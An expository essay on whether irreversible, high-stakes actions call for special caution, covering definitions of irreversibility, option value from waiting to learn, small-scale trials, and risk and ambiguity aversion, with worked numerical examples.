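# The case for caution about irreversible actions

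## What counts as irreversible, and what the argument claims

An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only with effort or sacrifice that is large relative to the stakes. Examples include felling an ancient forest and releasing a new organism into the wild. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued that such actions call for special caution. In its strong form, the argument is that someone may be right to hold back from an irreversible action even when the best available reasoning favours going ahead.

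Reversibility comes in degrees, and its natural measure is how much time, effort and money it takes to restore whatever mattered about the earlier state. If someone knocks a glass onto its side, it takes a second to stand it up again. If the glass falls off the table and breaks, someone has to sweep up the pieces and either buy another or glue it back together. Both accidents are reversible in some sense, but the second takes more to undo. How much more depends on the glass. One from a chain store can be replaced for a few coins, while a grandmother's glass is much harder to restore, because no shop sells one and glue brings back only part of what the owner cared about.

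### Undoing what mattered, and undoing everything

Restoring what mattered is a far smaller task than undoing every consequence. Suppose a woman wrongly tells a neighbour that the village baker is about to sell the business. The direct effect is the neighbour's false belief, which one conversation could correct. By the next morning, the neighbour has told four other people, so the correction takes five conversations, and one of the four has already ordered a wedding cake elsewhere. The woman can still repair the direct effect and most of the damage to the baker, but no one can trace every remark and changed plan that followed.

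The term "irreversible" helps people make choices only if it applies to some acts and not others. If it meant that some consequence remains, it would apply to every act. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gave the example of someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and so loses that working time for good. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as exactly what was done and when. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, noted that the term could also apply to nothing, since people with unlimited time, energy and resources could in principle undo the effects of any change.

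Their solution is to ask for whom a change is irreversible. An earlier paper, *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013), sets out three conditions. A change is irreversible for some party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, if the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and if the change destroys something that the party has reason to think nothing can replace (or creates something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste). The party can be one person or the whole of humanity. For example, when the government of Tanzania granted 99-year land leases to foreign investors, the change was irreversible for the smallholders who had farmed that land, though arguably reversible for the country.

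Whether a loss meets the condition about replacement depends on how people value the thing lost. People value some things as a means, and anything that does the same job can replace them. Pols and Romijn give the example of escargot tongs. Someone who breaks a pair can buy another that serves guests just as well. People value other things for their own sake, which philosophers call terminal value. A community that has lost a sacred grove does not get it back when somebody plants new trees. Compensating for a loss is also different from replacing what was lost. A loaf of bread may make up for the loss of a glass of water, but it is not a substitute for the water.

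The timescale matters just as much, and researchers are often careless about it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which one of the two concepts was important, and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Existing definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its fifth assessment report, counted a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. In its sixth report, the panel instead compared recovery with "the time scale of interest". If a crowd tramples a meadow in an afternoon and it takes ten years to grow back, the damage is irreversible by the older definition, but not by the newer one if the timescale of interest is centuries. Both definitions also consider only natural recovery and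 leave out what people could do to help, which somebody deciding whether to act would want to know.

Even a clearly irreversible change may not matter. Sunstein observed that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asked why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about the filling in of a local pond, which might be just as final. He answered that irreversibility alone cannot explain the difference, and that one also needs a view of what will be valuable to people who come later. The argument for caution therefore concerns acts that are both hard to undo and high in stakes.

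### Schubert and Garfinkel's account

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) gives the most usable definition for decisions. A decision is hard to reverse if leaving the present state is easier than getting back to it, just as dyeing a white cloth black is easier than making it white again. Schubert and Garfinkel wrote for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. Their examples are choices the movement faced: whether to ally itself with a political party, grow large, or relax its norms of honesty.

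The reversibility of a move from state A to state B can be defined as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. If returning costs 4 units, reversibility is 1/4. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost excludes whatever is lost by leaving B. For example, the direct cost of returning a built-up national park to wilderness includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals. The lost tax revenue from businesses that were there is also a real loss, but it is counted when comparing the two states, not as part of the cost of moving between them.

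The definition explains why the state that is easy to leave has an advantage. An apolitical movement can easily become political, so it keeps most of the opportunities open to political movements. A political movement can't easily start recruiting from all sides. The apolitical movement therefore has more option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

Schubert and Garfinkel were clear that this advantage can disappear. Reversibility has no value to people who know for certain how valuable each strategy is, because they will never want to turn back. It also has no value if they can never learn more than they know now, because they would never have a reason to use it. A strategy may also be worth adopting permanently if its expected value is much higher even assuming nobody ever abandons it.

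Measuring reversibility by the direct cost of returning to the earlier state leaves out harm done before the return. By this measure, wrongful imprisonment is highly reversible because opening a cell door takes almost no effort, but the prisoner's lost years aren't counted. When harm builds up until an act is reversed, a low direct cost of return is reassuring only if someone notices the mistake early.

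### Subtracting the cost of reversal

Schubert and Garfinkel offered considerations to weigh but no formula. A 2026 proposal supplies one that builds on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value already supports a good deal of caution. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) explains that the reason not to speed round a blind corner is the chance of hitting someone, which would be very bad even if it is unlikely. If speeding saves time worth 1 unit and carries a one in ten thousand chance of losing a million units, its expected value is about −99.

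The 2026 proposal is to rank acts by

EV − λR

where EV is the act's expected value, R is the cost of reversing it, and λ (lambda) is a number that sets how heavily reversal costs weigh. The idea was to help altruists who doubt that they can forecast the distant effects of anything they do. Such people may still be able to estimate what it would take to put particular, concrete things back as they were, and can use that estimate to choose between acts that already seem good.

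But the loss from reversing an act matters only in proportion to the chance that somebody will want to reverse it. A simple model shows how far the rule can go wrong. Suppose an act brings a benefit G if it goes well and, with probability p, does harm L instead. If nobody can ever reverse it, its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. Now suppose that if the act goes badly, people have a chance q of finding out in time to prevent the harm by accepting a loss R instead. If R is smaller than L, the possibility of reversal adds pq(L − R) to the expected value. If R is larger than L, it adds nothing, because people would rather accept the harm.

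With G = 100, L = 200, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the act is worth 70 if it is irreversible and 78 if reversal costs 40. Irreversibility therefore lowers its value by 8, and any reversal cost above 200 lowers it by the same amount. The penalty in the proposed rule has no such limit. With λ = 0.5 and a reversal cost of 1,000, the rule subtracts 500 and rejects the act, which would be worth doing even if it could never be reversed. If the chance of harm falls to 0.01, irreversibility lowers the act's value by only 0.8, but the rule still subtracts 500. Where reversal is strictly impossible, the penalty is infinite, so the rule forbids even the removal of an infected wisdom tooth.

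The rule still has some merit. Schubert and Garfinkel pointed out that people have usually not tried the hard-to-reverse options before, and so tend to know less about them. If a high R often goes with a high chance of error, R can serve as a rough warning sign. But it is a poor guide for comparing a well-understood permanent act, such as a routine operation, with one whose effects are largely unknown. Telling these apart requires an estimate of p, which is the kind of forecast the rule was meant to avoid.

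### The thesis and its three grounds

The claim is that when an act is irreversible and the stakes are high, an agent is sometimes right to refuse or postpone it, even if it looks better than the alternatives on the agent's present reasoning. This does not mean that every irreversible act is wrong. People also lose something when an agent acts later instead of now, and if that loss is large enough, caution is the mistake.

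A plan to dam the North Sea, which Doorn (2025) examined in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, shows what such an act might look like. Two barriers, one from France to the southwestern tip of England and the other from Scotland to Norway, would close off the sea. It would slowly become a freshwater lake, and the barriers would protect more than 25 million people from rising water. In a first assessment in 2020, Groeskamp and Kjellsson judged that over the next one to two hundred years the plan could prove technically and economically better than having each country raise its own defences. Their figures leave out the effects on marine life, on people who make their living from the sea, and on rainfall. An economist could fairly reply that the calculation should include these effects. The thesis becomes interesting if the dam still looks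 better than the alternative after someone has included them as well as anyone now can.

Planners who hesitated even then might have any of three grounds, which people often run together.

One ground for caution is expected learning. Forecasts of sea level will be better in twenty years, but a country can use them to decide whether to build the dam only if it hasn't already built it. EA Forum's *Option value* notes that waiting for information has value even for someone who cares only about expected value, whereas an older notion of option value, due to the economist Burton Weisbrod, depends on risk aversion. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* sets out the usual form of the argument: even if an act would be good to do now were this the only chance, we should hold off because we can still do it later. The argument doesn't apply if this really is the only chance,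 or if we will learn nothing more.

Risk aversion is a separate matter. It means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. For example, a risk-averse person might take a sure 100 over an even chance of 210 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 105 on average. A risk-averse planner might choose higher dykes over the great dam even without expecting to learn anything further. People disagree about whether this preference is reasonable when the welfare of others is at stake. Schubert and Garfinkel reported that the standard view among effective altruists was against it.

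Another reason for caution is distrust of one's own reasoning. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk and expects no new evidence may suspect that their calculation is wrong. Schubert and Garfinkel listed overconfidence among their secondary considerations. People imagine a few ways the future might go, assume there are no others, and so underestimate how many options a decision rules out. Such mistakes can affect any decision, but they can still be corrected if the decision is reversible.

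The grounds differ in how much of the thesis they support. Because of expected learning, an act that looks best when the only options are now and never can still be worse than waiting. This is consistent with expected value, since a calculation that includes waiting as an option gives the same answer. To refuse an act that the calculation ranks above waiting, an agent needs either an aversion to risk or a reason to doubt the calculation. That doubt has to be about something the agent cannot simply add as another probability, since otherwise the agent could just correct the calculation.

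Postponement also has a practical weakness, whichever argument supports it. Those who wait must keep choosing to wait, and one mistaken decision to act cannot be undone, however many times they refused before. Schubert and Garfinkel showed that if a movement repeatedly has the opportunity to take an irreversible step, and the chance that it does so never drops below some fixed level, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. If that chance is 1% a year, the probability that it has still not acted is about 37% after one century and 5% after three.

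The case for caution rests mostly on four reasons to doubt present reasoning. The concepts people use to state their goals may stop fitting the world as they discover more about what it contains. The moral views behind those goals may be mistaken. People's values change, so those who live with the results may not want what those who acted wanted. And people predict an act's effects less accurately the further ahead they look, while the effects of an irreversible act continue.

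## The value of waiting to learn

Economists worked out the case for waiting to learn in 1974 by studying decisions about wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits and so justify restricting it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

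### Developing wild land

Suppose a planner can develop a tract of wild land now, develop it later or leave it alone, and that development is permanent. She knows roughly what development would earn, but she doesn't know what the land will be worth if it stays wild, because nobody has yet tested its plants for medicinal uses. Analysts often replace an unknown like this with its average. This favours development because it ignores what the planner could learn by waiting.

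Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the reasoning in a simple form. Let D be what the land would be worth later if developed, and P what it would be worth if still wild. A planner who has kept the land wild but learned nothing must choose on averages, so her prospects are worth

max(E[D], E[P])

where E stands for expected value. If she learns D and P before choosing, she takes whichever is larger, and her prospects are worth

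E[max(D, P)]

The second amount is never smaller, since she could always ignore the news and choose as before. It is larger whenever the news might change her mind. But if she has already developed the land, the news is worth nothing to her, because she gets D whatever the news is. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of keeping the land wild without changing the value of developing it. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the planner maximises expected value throughout.

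The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a forest that can be kept or cleared. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if it turns out to hold very valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. A planner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, while one who has to commit today must make the same choice for both.

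Waiting can add value even when development looks much better on average. Fisher and Hanemann's example was a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which might help breeders produce corn that doesn't need replanting. Using partly invented figures, they gave preservation a 25% chance of bringing any benefit and development a 90% chance. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The prospect of learning still added $0.328 billion to the case for preservation, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds that amount.

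Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper treats irreversibility as reducing the benefits of an act. A planner then weighs those reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way. Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that planners should leave all wild land alone.

### A basic example

Suppose an irreversible act gains 20 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

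0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4

If the choice is now or never, someone who cares only about expected value should act. But suppose they can instead keep the choice open for a year at a cost of 2, and will know by then which way the act would turn out. (Anyone who drops the plan for good avoids this cost.) They will act if the news is good and do nothing if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10

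The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. Acting now carries a 0.4 chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 8. Waiting removes that loss and costs 2, for a net gain of 6. It would be worthwhile at any cost below 8.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, which give different numbers. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) works out how the two measures are related, and a journal published the analysis the next year as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

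Quasi-option value, the older measure, comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. It is the value of being able to use later information, given that one has put off the act. It can be found by comparing two people who both wait a year. One learns how the act would turn out, and her position is worth 10. The other learns nothing, so he still expects the act to be worth 4 and goes ahead, but the delay reduces its value by 2, leaving him with 2. The quasi-option value is the difference between their positions, 10 − 2 = 8.

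The other measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment. Companies face much the same problem as the planner. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that they usually cannot recover what they spend on a project but can often delay it until they know more about prices and costs. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the value of the best choice when waiting is possible minus the value of the best choice when the decision is now or never. In the example, this is 10 − 4 = 6.

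The quasi-option value thus measures what the information is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what they gain overall by being able to wait. To get from one to the other, Traeger used a third quantity, the simple option value. This is what it is worth to be able to act later even without learning anything, compared with never acting, and here it is 2. When acting now has a positive value but waiting is better still, the relation is

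Dixit-Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − value of acting now

or 6 = 8 + 2 − 4.

The difference matters if someone uses the wrong number to decide. Suppose keeping the choice open costs 9 instead of 2. Waiting is then worth 12 − 9 = 3, which is less than the 4 from acting now. The quasi-option value is still 8, because the information would be just as useful to someone who waited. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because acting now is better than waiting. Delay is therefore right whenever the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value is not enough to prove it.

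The OECD chapter uses the names differently, defining quasi-option value as the gap between waiting and the better of the two immediate choices. In the example, that gap is 6, the number Traeger assigns to Dixit and Pindyck. The chapter is clearer about a more practical danger, counting the same benefit twice. Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that left out the chance to learn; it is not an extra good that a forest provides, like timber or clean water. Someone who has already worked out that waiting is worth 10 would count the chance to learn twice by adding another 8.

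Few studies estimate the value of waiting to learn in real environmental decisions, and they disagree on how much it matters. According to the OECD's review, Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that this mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost respondents attached to committing at once, rather than taking another year to learn more, was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. But the survey covered 158 people and one lake, and answers about hypothetical payments are weak evidence of what people would really pay.

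### Unreliable news and acts that can be undone

Few people who wait can expect perfect information. Suppose that what arrives after a year is a signal, such as an expert report, that is right with probability q whether the truth is good or bad. Someone who acts only on a favourable report gains 20 if the act is good and the report is right, and loses 20 if the act is bad and the report is wrong. Waiting is then worth

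0.6q × 20 − 0.4(1 − q) × 20 − 2 = 20q − 10

This formula holds only for q above 0.6. A less reliable report would not change the decision, because the act would still be worth doing on average even after an unfavourable report. The person would lose 2 by waiting and then act anyway, which leaves them with 2.

Waiting beats acting now when 20q − 10 is greater than 4, so q has to be above 0.7. When q is between 0.6 and 0.7, the report is informative enough to change the decision but not enough to justify the delay. At q = 0.65, for instance, waiting is worth 3, compared with 4 for acting now. Forthcoming research is a reason to wait only if it will be informative enough to justify the delay, a condition people often overlook.

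Now go back to perfect information, and suppose that someone who has acted can undo the act at a cost of k once the news arrives and before any harm occurs. They keep the gain of 20 if the act was good and pay k if it was bad. Acting first is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4k = 12 − 0.4k

Acting first, and undoing the act if the news is bad, is worth 12 − 0.4k, where k is the loss from undoing it. This exceeds the 10 from waiting if k is below 5, because waiting loses 2 for certain, while acting first has a 0.4 chance of losing k. If k is 3, acting first is worth 10.8 and caution is a mistake. If k is 10, acting first is worth only 8, so waiting is better even though the loss from undoing the act is just half as large as the harm. The value of k must also include any harm that occurs before the news arrives.

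The argument thus needs three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility (at least in the sense that undoing the act takes more than a little money or effort), and the chance to learn something in time that could change the choice. As Graham-Tomasi (1985) stated in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, the prospect of learning should not affect the original decision if nobody can find out that it was wrong. The relevant discovery may be scientific, but people can also discover that their moral views were mistaken.

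The conditions don't always favour inaction either. Fisher and Hanemann's study of water pollution, *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), treated the failure to control pollution as the irreversible choice, because a damaged lake may never recover.

### Why the irreversibility effect is not a general rule

Henry called his result the "irreversibility effect", and economists now use the term for the broader claim that the more people expect to learn, the more flexibility they should keep today. For a single all-or-nothing act, the claim holds as long as the information arrives whether or not one acts, because learning then makes waiting more attractive and leaves the value of acting unchanged. But many important decisions are about how much to do, such as how much of its coal a government should burn.

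Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development. One difficulty is that a single number can no longer express the correction for ignoring learning. Graham-Tomasi explained that the total gain from learning differs from the tax per acre that would make a planner who ignores learning develop the right amount. The two are easy to confuse when the only choices are to develop all the land or none of it.

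The prospect of learning more can still favor caution when a planner can develop only part of the land. Graham-Tomasi proved that, when each further acre of development brings a smaller benefit, a planner who expects perfect information develops no more land at first than one who doesn't, and usually less. His model assumes that today's development affects tomorrow's welfare only by limiting tomorrow's choices. The result may not hold when today's choice also affects later welfare directly.

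Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, supplied the standard test for whether the prospect of better information should lead someone to do more or less now. Let x be the amount they do now, and let J(x, π) be the best expected result they can achieve later if their beliefs are then π (the probabilities they give to the various possibilities). Better information makes later beliefs more spread out, because both good and bad news move them further. The best x depends on how much a small increase in x adds to J. If that quantity is concave in π, its average falls as beliefs spread out, so better information lowers the best x. If it is convex, its average and the best x both rise.

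Either can happen in ordinary cases. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) discussed one of Epstein's examples in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A company must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the company should buy fewer machines when it expects to learn the price. If they can't, it should buy more, because extra workers would be of little use without machines if the price turned out to be high. In this second case, the prospect of learning makes an irreversible purchase more attractive.

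*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a substance that may prove harmful, once now and again later. The damage depends on the accumulated total. Before the later consumption, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. The paper examines whether the society should consume less now if it expects better science.

Better science has two opposite effects on current consumption, even if the society can later cut its exposure as far as it likes. People will make better decisions later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later consumption will also vary more, because it will depend more on what they learn, and many people save in response to a more variable future. Economists call the strength of that response prudence. If v is the utility of consumption, risk aversion is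 A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, or where the damage can take only two values, Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces current consumption if and only if P is at least 2A.

Economists often use utility functions in which risk aversion is A = γ/c and prudence is P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ measures risk aversion relative to how much people have. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ must be below 1. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and economists would need a value of about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. People with a γ above 1 should consume more of the suspect substance if they expect the science to improve. So when people are more averse to risk, the prospect of learning can justify less precaution today.

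Adding irreversibility does not always restore the expected result. In simulations with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that the best level of present consumption fell from 10 to 4 as the science improved, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the substance once it had built up. With γ = 2 and the same irreversibility, a small improvement in the science lowered consumption at one point and raised it at another.

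Narain and colleagues thought that economists had given up on the effect too easily. They argued that it can hold even where the sufficient conditions in the literature fail, and that real exceptions are rare. They based part of their defence on a new definition, under which the effect holds if better information moves people's choice closer to the most flexible option, whatever that is. This helps the case for caution less than it may seem to, because the most flexible option for a company may be to own more machines, and the effect can then hold while the company makes a larger irreversible investment.

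Later work has not produced a general rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. This test is useful, but it has to be applied case by case. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, identified all the kinds of model in which the question has a definite answer. These include the classic models, but in general the answer is ambiguous. Gollier and Treich judged that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it.

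The argument from learning is therefore strong for decisions such as whether to build a dam or clear a forest. For questions such as how much carbon dioxide to emit this decade, irreversible damage and improving science aren't enough to make the case for caution without a calculation.

### Learning by acting on a small scale

The argument so far assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, but some information comes only from acting. For example, an oil company that wants to know whether there is oil off the coast of California has to drill exploratory wells. The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann, who called this kind of learning "dependent learning" in their 1985 reply, agreed that it strengthens the case for some development, but thought such cases less common than Freeman's argument suggested. Usually the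 main uncertainty is about the value of what would be lost, and a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a plant without clearing the forest where it grows.

In the basic example, suppose that waiting alone teaches nothing, but that carrying out a tenth of the act reveals how the whole would turn out. If the news is good, the remaining nine tenths follow a year later, for a total gain of 20. If it is bad, the trial has lost 2 and the rest never happens. With the cost of delay still at 2, the trial is worth

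0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 2 − 2 = 9.2

That is far better than acting in full, which is worth 4, or waiting without learning, which is worth 2, and only slightly worse than waiting for free and perfect information, which is worth 10. A trial that carries out a fraction s of the act is worth 10 − 8s, so it beats acting in full if s is less than three quarters.

Whether a trial is cautious or bold depends on the alternative. A planner who runs a trial does more of the irreversible act at first than one who can learn everything by waiting. But without the trial, and with nothing to learn by waiting, the best choice in the example would be to do all of it at once. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, studied a version of Arrow and Fisher's model where information may arrive by itself but is more likely to arrive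 if some of the land has been developed. In some cases, the chance to learn by developing likewise led the planner to preserve more land, and the amount preserved grew with the chance that outside research would also give an answer. They suggested applying the model to shale gas, since extraction reveals both how much gas there is and how much damage it does.

The best size for a trial depends on how much more a larger one would reveal. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If so, a planner who wants to learn should develop the smallest possible amount. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that developing a second acre may reveal less than the first but still reveal something, in which case the best trial could be of intermediate size.

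A trial may be too small or too short to reveal the harm. Gollier and colleagues noted that the risk of asbestosis seems to depend on how long a person has been exposed to asbestos, so a builder who tried the material for a month would have learned little about the risk. A trial may also do harm out of proportion to its size. If someone releases a few insects of a new species and they breed, the trial can do as much damage as a full release. In the basic example, a trial that brings the whole loss of 20 whenever the act is bad is worth only 12 − 8 − 2 = 2, which is less than acting in full from the start.

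## Whether aversion to risk is itself a reason for caution

Sometimes neither waiting nor running a small trial would provide useful information. In that case, the act in the basic example, which has a 60% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of losing 20, is worth 4 on average. A risk-averse person might still refuse, because an average gain of 4 seems too small to justify the risk of losing 20. Philosophers disagree about whether this refusal is reasonable.

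### Diminishing marginal value

An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and this alone explains a good deal of risk aversion. *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, by Zhao, gives the example of someone who values x dollars at √x. To this person, a sure $100 is worth 10, while an even chance of $200 or nothing is worth only about 7.1, although it also pays $100 on average.

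The effect depends on how much people already have. Suppose the gains and losses in the basic example are in millions of dollars, and two towns both value their wealth by its square root. For a town with $100 million, acting is worth 0.6√120 + 0.4√80 ≈ 10.15 and doing nothing is worth 10, so it should act. For a town with $25 million, acting is worth about 4.92 and doing nothing is worth 5, so it should refuse. Both choices maximise expected value, measured by how much the money benefits residents.

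This is no extra reason for caution if the figures already measure value, as they do in the basic example. It also doesn't seem to apply to goods such as saving lives. Zhao describes a game-show contestant playing for a charity that spends every $5 on another malaria net. The contestant has won $50,000 and can stake it on a question that pays $1 million, with a 10% chance of answering correctly. The gamble is worth $100,000 on average, and the last net protects someone just as well as the first, yet many people would think it permissible to keep the $50,000.

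Someone could reply that each further unit of goodness counts for less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that even a person who ranks outcomes by total welfare can consistently weight welfare this way. But then rescuing a child would count for less in a happy world than in a miserable one, which is hard to believe.

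Diminishing value cannot fully explain people's attitudes to money either. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt cites a theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000. It shows that if someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, and diminishing value is their only reason, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

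### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which people can reasonably avoid risk even when the figures already measure value. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, a decision depends on how much someone values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give to what happens if things go badly. For an act with two possible outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

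worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, and the basic act is worth

−20 + 0.36 × 40 = −5.6

so they refuse it. Squaring the probability has a simple interpretation. The act scores what it would be worth on average if someone ran it twice, independently, and received only the worse of the two results.

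With more outcomes, the person starts from the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up is sure to be worth at least 1. It has an 80% chance of being worth at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above a stable job worth 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up job is worth only 3.10, so a risk-averse person takes the stable job.

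The main evidence for the theory is a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people may prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. Under expected utility theory, if getting nothing has a value of 0, the first preference requires the large benefit to be worth less than twice the small one, and the second requires it to be worth more than twice as much. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* notes that a defender of expected utility must therefore call these preferences irrational or redescribe the outcomes, for instance by including regret. Buchak's theory permits both preferences. With r(p) = p², anyone who values the large benefit at between 4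 and 200 times the small one will have them.

Risk aversion of this kind also makes irreversibility a greater drawback. If the person can undo the basic act before it does any harm, at a loss of 10, its expected value rises from 4 to 8. With r(p) = p², its score rises from −5.6 to 0.8. The option to undo the act therefore adds 6.4 to the score, compared with 4 to the expected value, and the person now goes ahead.

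But the theory does not explain why high stakes should call for special caution. If every gain and loss in the basic example were a million times smaller, the score would still be negative, so the same person would refuse a trivial bet. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory allows attitudes to risk to vary with the stakes. It also criticizes Buchak's theory for allowing someone who is indifferent between two options to object to letting a coin decide between them.

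### Unknown probabilities

Some people avoid gambles whose probabilities they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because if the chance of drawing red is below half, the chance of drawing black must be above half.

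Someone who follows Buchak's theory may refuse the basic act even if they know that the chance of success is exactly 0.6. An ambiguity-averse person might accept it at a known chance of 0.6 but refuse if they knew only that the chance lay between 0.4 and 0.8. One common rule is to judge an act by the least favourable probability in the range. A person who uses this rule declines because the act is worth −4 at 0.4, although it is worth +4 at 0.6, the middle of the range.

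Ambiguity aversion is probably more relevant than ordinary risk aversion to many irreversible acts, because people have rarely tried them. But the consequences of doing nothing can be just as hard to estimate, and in that case ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour either choice.

### Taking risks for other people

High-stakes decisions mostly affect people other than those who make them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three views of such decisions: the decision-maker may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the attitudes of those affected.

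Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that when we choose for other people, we should defer to their attitudes to risk. If we don't know someone's attitude, we should presume that they would take a risk only if every reasonable person would. We can't ask the people of the next two centuries about theirs, so Buchak concludes that governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. Buchak offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle. On this view, good outcomes still count for something, so a precaution can cost too much.

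Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason for the default. They point out that it gives more weight to the complaint that someone took too many risks than to the complaint that someone took too few. Its support comes mainly from particular cases. In one, a climber leads a roped group in bad weather and cannot consult the others, some of whom would rather turn back. Most people would say the leader should descend. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this better than the default does. That duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

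They also show that deference can conflict with impartiality. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences Allais described, and a policymaker must choose between two policies:

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small | small | small |
| First policy: Bob | large | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large | nothing | small |
| Second policy: Bob | small | small | nothing |

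Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which, so an impartial policymaker has no reason to prefer either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's preferences about risk probably don't show what is in their best interest, which weakens the case for deferring to those preferences.

The philosopher Katie Steele rejects ordinary risk aversion as a moral reason but keeps a role for caution. If caution just means describing and valuing consequences correctly, it is trivially a moral reason. Steele suggests instead that there may be a benchmark we ought to aspire to, and that it changes how much gains and losses count. Suppose a government owes its citizens at least their present standard of living, and any shortfall counts double. The basic act, with a 0.6 chance of gaining 20 and a 0.4 chance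 of losing 20, is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4, and the government should refuse it.

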